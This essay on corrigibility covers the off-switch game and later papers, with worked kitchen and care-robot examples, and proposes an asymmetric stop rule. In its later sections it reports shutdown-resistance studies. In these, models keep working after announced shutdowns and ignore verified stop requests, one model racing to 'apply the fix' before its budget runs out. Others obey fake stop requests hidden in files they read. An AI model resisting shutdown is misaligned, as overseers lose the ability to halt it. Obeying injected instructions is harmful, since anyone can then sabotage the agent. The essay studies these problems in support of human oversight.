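Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when a robot would have reason to leave its own off switch working. They modeled this as an assistance game, in which a robot tries to serve a person's goals while uncertain what they are. The robot can act immediately, bypassing the person; switch itself off; or propose the action and wait for the person to either let it proceed or switch it off.

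Suppose the action is worth +5 to the person with probability 0.8 and −10 otherwise, and the robot being off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 10 = 2 on average. If the person knows whether the action is good and always chooses correctly, waiting for her decision is worth 0.8 × 5 = 4 on average, because she blocks every bad action. The robot therefore does better by not disabling the switch.

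Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved this in general. If the person chooses rationally, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot is uncertain whether the action is good or bad. The robot therefore has a reason to wait even if it isn't built to obey, because waiting loses nothing and leaves the decision to someone who knows whether the action is good.

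The result weakens if the person makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not offer the child a big red off switch. When the robot's estimate of the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they find that

incentive to wait = σ² · E[π′] − |μ| · P(correction).

Here π′ measures how sharply the person's chance of allowing an action rises with the action's value, and P(correction) is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how well her choices track what is good for her. The second term is the loss the robot would expect if she overruled it at random. As the robot becomes certain, the first term shrinks to zero, and any chance that she makes a mistake gives the robot a reason to bypass her.

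### A flinch in place of the switch

Now remove the switch and let the robot rely on a noisy sign, such as the woman's lean. Let s be the robot's hit rate for bad actions and f its false alarm rate for good ones. If the robot cancels the action whenever it detects a lean, the average value is

0.8 × 5 × (1 − f) − 0.2 × 10 × (1 − s) = 2 − 4f + 2s.

Ignoring the sign is worth 2, so the robot should heed it only if s/f is greater than 2. More generally, if the action is good with probability p, a good action gains g and a bad one loses l, the robot should heed the sign when

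s/f > pg / ((1 − p)l).

The same condition follows from the analysis by Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, who allow any pattern of beliefs and let people err at different rates for good and bad actions. (Their main theorem has a wrong term as printed, but the proof has the right one.)

| Chance that the action is good | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Value of ignoring the sign | Value of heeding it |
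|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.1 | 2.00 | 3.20 |
| 80% | 0.5 | 0.3 | 2.00 | 1.80 |
| 98% | 0.8 | 0.1 | 4.70 | 4.37 |

At 80% confidence, the robot responds to the good detector and ignores the poor one. At 98%, it needs a ratio of 24.5, so it also ignores the good detector, whose ratio is only 8. This change comes entirely from the robot's greater confidence, since the detector and the woman are the same as before.

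With the good detector, the robot ignores a lean once it is more than about 94% confident that she doesn't mind the route. If it treats an evening without a detected lean as evidence that she doesn't mind, one such evening raises its confidence from 80% to about 95%, so it will ignore her the next time she leans back.

The loss from stopping matters as much as the robot's confidence. When the robot is 98% confident, a detected lean means a 14% chance that something is wrong. That was enough to justify a pause when the harm was twenty times as bad as a needless interruption. Here, stopping gives up the whole benefit of the action, which is half as large as the harm, so the chance of a problem would have to exceed 33% to justify stopping. Designers can therefore make the same robot defer more by making stops brief and easy to reverse.

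A command would normally be a more reliable sign than a lean. If the robot heard "stop" in 95% of bad cases and 1% of good ones, it would obey until its confidence passed about 99.5%. That cut-off is much higher than the one for a lean, but a robot that treats commands purely as evidence will still ignore them once it is sure enough.

### Why deference from uncertainty is fragile

*The Veto Variable* (2026) sets out the conditions for this kind of deference. The robot's uncertainty must be well calibrated, meaning that actions it considers 80% likely to be good turn out good about 80% of the time. The robot must also treat human interventions as informative. And it must have no other way to get the same information, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged. Otherwise it could disable the switch, get the information elsewhere and decide for itself.

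The same paper cites an objection by Carey, who showed that a robot with mistaken assumptions about a person's values or rationality can remain incorrigible within this framework. The kitchen robot might wrongly assume that the woman leans back equally often from good and bad routes. The ratio s/f would then be 1, and no number of leans would change the robot's estimate.

However, *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when people are not perfectly rational, a robot of this kind will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

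Defenders of this approach can reply that a robot is helping when it ignores a mistaken signal. If its 98% estimate is accurate, the woman is better off by 0.33 per action when it carries on. But she can't easily check that estimate, and she most needs to stop the robot when it is wrong. If the true chance is 80%, ignoring her leaves her worse off by 1.2 per action. Heeding every lean would therefore be better if the robot were overconfident in this way more than about 22% of the time.

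Thorstad's other defence is that a request to shut down should itself change the agent's mind. Thorstad compares the agent to a dog that wants to eat something disgusting but drops it when told to. An agent that cares about human preferences has a reason to comply, and an emphatic request also suggests that something terrible may be about to happen. The arithmetic supports this, because if the bad outcome were worth −200 instead of −10, the ratio needed at 98% confidence would fall from 24.5 to about 1.2, and the robot would heed almost any informative sign.

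That defence is stronger for spoken objections than for flinches. The woman may lean back in much the same way whether the pan is about to drip on her sleeve or set fire to the curtains, but she would shout different things. For the defence to work, the robot must also have considered the possibility of a fire. Thorstad's scepticism about catastrophe may be right, but it gives little reason to expect the robot to accept correction of ordinary mistakes, where the stakes are too low to outweigh its confidence.

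A second lean could also restore the robot's deference if it were independent of the first. But leans a second apart are rarely independent, and if the robot waits until a second evening for another one, it may already have done the harm.

Designers could instead keep the robot more uncertain than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this makes the robot less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from, which is very large for a household robot.

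### When the machine knows more than the person

The original game assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the robot does. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped that assumption. In their main example, a person wants an AI to delete some files. She knows which version of the operating system she has, and the AI knows whether its code was written for the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

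| | Old-style code | New-style code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks before running the code, the person's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which is worth 1 on average. If the AI runs old-style code without asking and asks only about new-style code, the average rises to 1.75. So the AI's best policy is to act without asking half the time, even when the person is perfectly rational and shares its goals.

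Garber and colleagues proved that the AI can always wait without loss if the person knows everything it knows, and never needs to wait if it knows everything she knows. When neither knows everything the other knows, telling the person more can make the AI ask less. In a variant of the example, the AI always asks when she knows only the first digit of the version number, but runs one type of code without asking once she knows the full number. The extra information allows a better joint policy, which happens to involve less asking.

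The kitchen robot may measure the oil's temperature and the width of the gap, while the woman knows what she likes. As the robot learns her tastes, it gets closer to knowing everything she knows and loses its reasons to wait. The proofs assume shared goals, a single round, a rational person and feedback that is no burden to give, and Garber and colleagues leave open how often such examples arise in practice. They also note that the payoff the AI maximises may not capture everything the person wants, in which case the policy with the highest payoff could bypass her for the wrong reasons.

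### Ranking safety above usefulness

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) describes an agent whose deference does not depend on uncertainty. The agent scores each option on five separate measures, in order of priority: waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and being useful. The weights differ enough that no gain in usefulness can make up for failing to wait for approval.

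For example, suppose usefulness ranges from −10 to 10 and the weights are 100, 70, 60, 50 and 1. Waiting scores +1 on the first measure and acting without approval scores −1, so waiting is ahead by 200 points. Acting could make up at most 120 points for truthfulness, 50 for avoiding irreversible effects and 20 for usefulness, a total of 190. The agent therefore waits whether it is 80% or 99.99% confident.

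Nayebi's first theorem is that in a single round, the best policy for such an agent is to wait, leave the switch alone, tell the truth, minimise irreversible effects and only then pursue its task. This holds whatever each side knows, so it avoids the problem in the file example. If the agent's learned measures are slightly inaccurate, the chance of a violation grows at most in proportion to the error.

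A further theorem extends the guarantee to many rounds and to copies that the agent makes of itself, but the extended guarantee is weak. As printed, the theorem requires the safety margins to exceed a term that grows with the weight on future rounds. Given how the margins are defined, they can exceed it only if the agent values each round less than one-ninth as much as the round before. The bound on the chance of a violation then grows more than ninefold with each extra round, so it is almost useless for a robot that plans a whole dinner.

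Nayebi also shows that corrigibility alone doesn't ensure a good outcome. To ensure one, the person must also be vigilant, meaning that she switches the agent off whenever stopping looks better given what she knows, and switching it off must not itself do harm. It is hard to stay that vigilant while eating soup. Implicit signals could help, since a lean could prompt the robot to ask again. But if designers let a relaxed face count as approval, the robot could meet the requirement to wait and still proceed without anyone having decided that it should.

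Other researchers have also looked beyond uncertainty alone. *The Oversight Game* (2025) studies when to use limited human oversight, without trying to infer preferences. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for keeping uncertainty but adding values that no amount of a lesser good can outweigh, which is close to Nayebi's idea.

### Signals that people choose in order to inform

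In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) show that a robot can be impossible to redirect simply because it interprets people too literally. In their example, a person and a robot take turns adding blocks to a stack of two. They could build either of two shapes. The first needs two more blocks at the side, and the second needs one at the side and one on top. The person wants the first shape, so she puts a block at the side.

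A literal robot assumes that she is working towards her goal without considering what it will infer. Someone who wanted the second shape would also start at the side half the time. If the robot's initial probability for the first shape is b, her move therefore raises it only to

2b / (1 + b).

If b is 20%, the result is 33%, so the robot puts its block on top and builds the wrong shape. Putting her own block on top instead would also have ruined the shape she wanted. Whenever b is below one-third, nothing she does in that round will get the right shape built.

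The alternative is a robot that assumes people choose their moves partly to inform it. It reasons that someone who wanted the second shape could have made that clear by starting on top. It therefore takes a block at the side as a signal for the first shape and becomes certain of that goal, whatever it believed before. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that if every goal has its own signalling move, and the person loses nothing by signalling, one round of this reasoning produces the best possible joint strategy.

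The theorem applies when the person is almost perfectly rational and understands how the robot will interpret her, and when the true goal is on the robot's list. Corrigibility here means that she can steer the robot to any goal on that list, not that she can switch it off. The solution can backfire when the person isn't trying to inform the robot. If she wanted the second shape, she would start at the side half the time, and the robot would then confidently build the first shape.

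This solution is least suitable for behaviour like flinching, because people don't flinch deliberately to inform anyone. The result instead supports using deliberate signals whose meaning both sides know, such as "stop".

### What commands add

A person can give a command while calm, even about harm she has only heard about. A command can convey urgency, and it can carry authority that a wince doesn't have. It also makes failure easier to notice. If the robot ignores a lean, the woman may never realise it could have responded, but if it ignores "stop", she knows at once that something is wrong and can shut it down.

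Commands need interpretation too. *Making Sense of Stop* (2021) examined 132 uses of "stop" by people directing a robot through an unfamiliar building, with experimenters secretly playing the robot. In 40 cases, "stop" was part of a route, as in "stop at wall". In seven, it answered a question from the robot, such as how far to go ("until I tell you to stop"). Another 14 came when the robot had already finished, and the other 71 while it was carrying out an instruction. In 12 of those 71, the person went on to correct or replace the instruction.

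The paper lists seven things a robot might do in response, including halting for good, pausing and then resuming, waiting for a correction, and never repeating the action. But most of this ambiguity is about what the robot should do after it halts. In all 71 cases where the robot was carrying out an instruction, it could have halted first and then worked out what to do next.

Language models can misread even explicit commands. In an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, which Thorstad reviews, three models kept solving maths problems in 88–95% of trials after an announced shutdown should have ended the session. Another team eliminated this behaviour in three leading models by explaining exactly how to shut down, which suggests that much of the resistance came from unclear or conflicting instructions.

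Clearer commands don't completely remove the problem. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models by inserting stop requests into recorded sessions of AI agents doing software work. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from their operator. They failed to comply in 0.8%, 3.6% and 1.4% of tests on three sets of tasks. One request included a notice that the agent had used 95% of its budget and an instruction to terminate immediately. Kimi K3 treated the request as a deadline and wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

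Without the signature check, compliance was much worse. On one set of tasks, non-compliance rose from 11.7% to 47.5% for Qwen 3.8 27B and from 0% to 23.0% for Anthropic's Fable 5. Biyani and colleagues also hid fake stop requests in files that the agents read. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which usually obeyed real requests, stopped for 26 of 32 fake ones, while Qwen stopped for none. A kitchen robot can reasonably stop for anyone who shouts, but a software agent that stops for anyone is easy to sabotage. The agent has to verify who is asking, and an implicit signal such as a flinch can't carry a signature.

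Some models confirmed that a request to stop was genuine but carried on. In the sessions based on real developers' work, 61% of the non-compliant responses came after such a confirmation. In these tests, the model decided whether to stop, but developers can avoid relying on that decision by having the software that runs the agent end the process.

### An asymmetric rule

These results suggest treating discomfort and commands differently:

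- Discomfort may make the system pause, slow down, back away or ask, but it never authorises anything the system could not otherwise do.
- Apparent comfort never overrides a command.
- When someone entitled to stop the system tells it to stop, it stops whatever it estimates the consequences to be.

Discomfort should only ever restrict what the system may do, because wrongly loosening a restriction is worse than wrongly adding one. Suppose a care robot sees a man it looks after grimace and infers that he is in pain. If it is wrong, asking him about the pain does little harm, but giving him a second painkiller could hurt him. The rule lets the robot respond to the grimace by asking him or calling a carer, but not by changing the dose.

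The drawback of the rule is that people can be uncomfortable because a machine is doing too little. The woman may look alarmed because oil is smoking on the stove while the robot stands still, but the rule doesn't let the robot treat her expression as permission to intervene. Designers and owners therefore have to decide in advance what it may do in an emergency, such as turning off the stove, and they will sometimes fail to foresee an action it needs to take.

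A robot should not treat comfort after a command as permission to resume, because people often relax once a machine has stopped. If the woman says "stop" and then leans back contentedly, that is evidence that stopping worked, and the robot should wait until someone tells it to start again. If the robot paused only because she flinched, her original request for dinner still stands. For a harmless task, it can continue more slowly or further away once she settles. If it is holding a hot pan, it should put the pan down and ask before continuing.

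If the system always stops on command, regardless of its estimates, the cut-off at 94% or 99.5% confidence no longer applies. Engineers can build this with a separate controller that cuts or redirects the motors and takes no input from the route-planning software. The planner could still act in ways that discourage people from giving the command, so the defences against feedback gaming are still necessary.

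### What the rule costs

Suppose the robot makes 1,000 trips and 98% of them are good, with the same values as before. Suppose also that a pause carries a penalty of 0.25 and prevents the harm in half of the bad cases, because the woman then speaks up. The table compares three ways of responding to the signs against ignoring them all.

| Response | Needless stops | Correct stops | Change in total value |
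|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel the trip after a lean | 98 | 16 | −330 |
| Pause after a lean | 98 | 16 | +52 |
| Cancel the trip after a command | 10 | 19 | +141 |

These figures are illustrative, but they show why the rule shouldn't treat a lean as a command to stop completely. Cancelling dinner 98 times for nothing does more harm than the 16 correct stops prevent. Pausing is worthwhile by these figures, although the woman would still face about six needless pauses for every correct one.

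Obeying every command loses little even when the robot is nearly always right. If 99.8% of trips were good, needless stops would lose about 50 points over 1,000 trips and correct stops would save about 19, a net loss of about 31 points out of a total of about 4,970. That small loss is worth accepting to be able to stop the robot when it is wrongly confident.

Some other ways to make agents accept shutdown give up much more performance. Thorstad calls this loss a "safety tax" and illustrates it with agents that Cullen and colleagues trained to be indifferent to how long they run. In a simple game, such an agent chooses at random between a short session and a longer one, even if it could collect far more coins in the longer one. Its loss grows without limit as the number of extra coins rises. Under the asymmetric rule, the loss from mistaken commands can't exceed the value of the good actions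 they interrupt.

Stopping can itself do harm, as with the hot pan, and the table doesn't account for this. If a robot is lifting the woman's father out of the bath when she says "stop", it has to lower him to the nearest safe position and stay there. Designers should choose that position in advance, so that the robot can't decide that finishing the job is safest.
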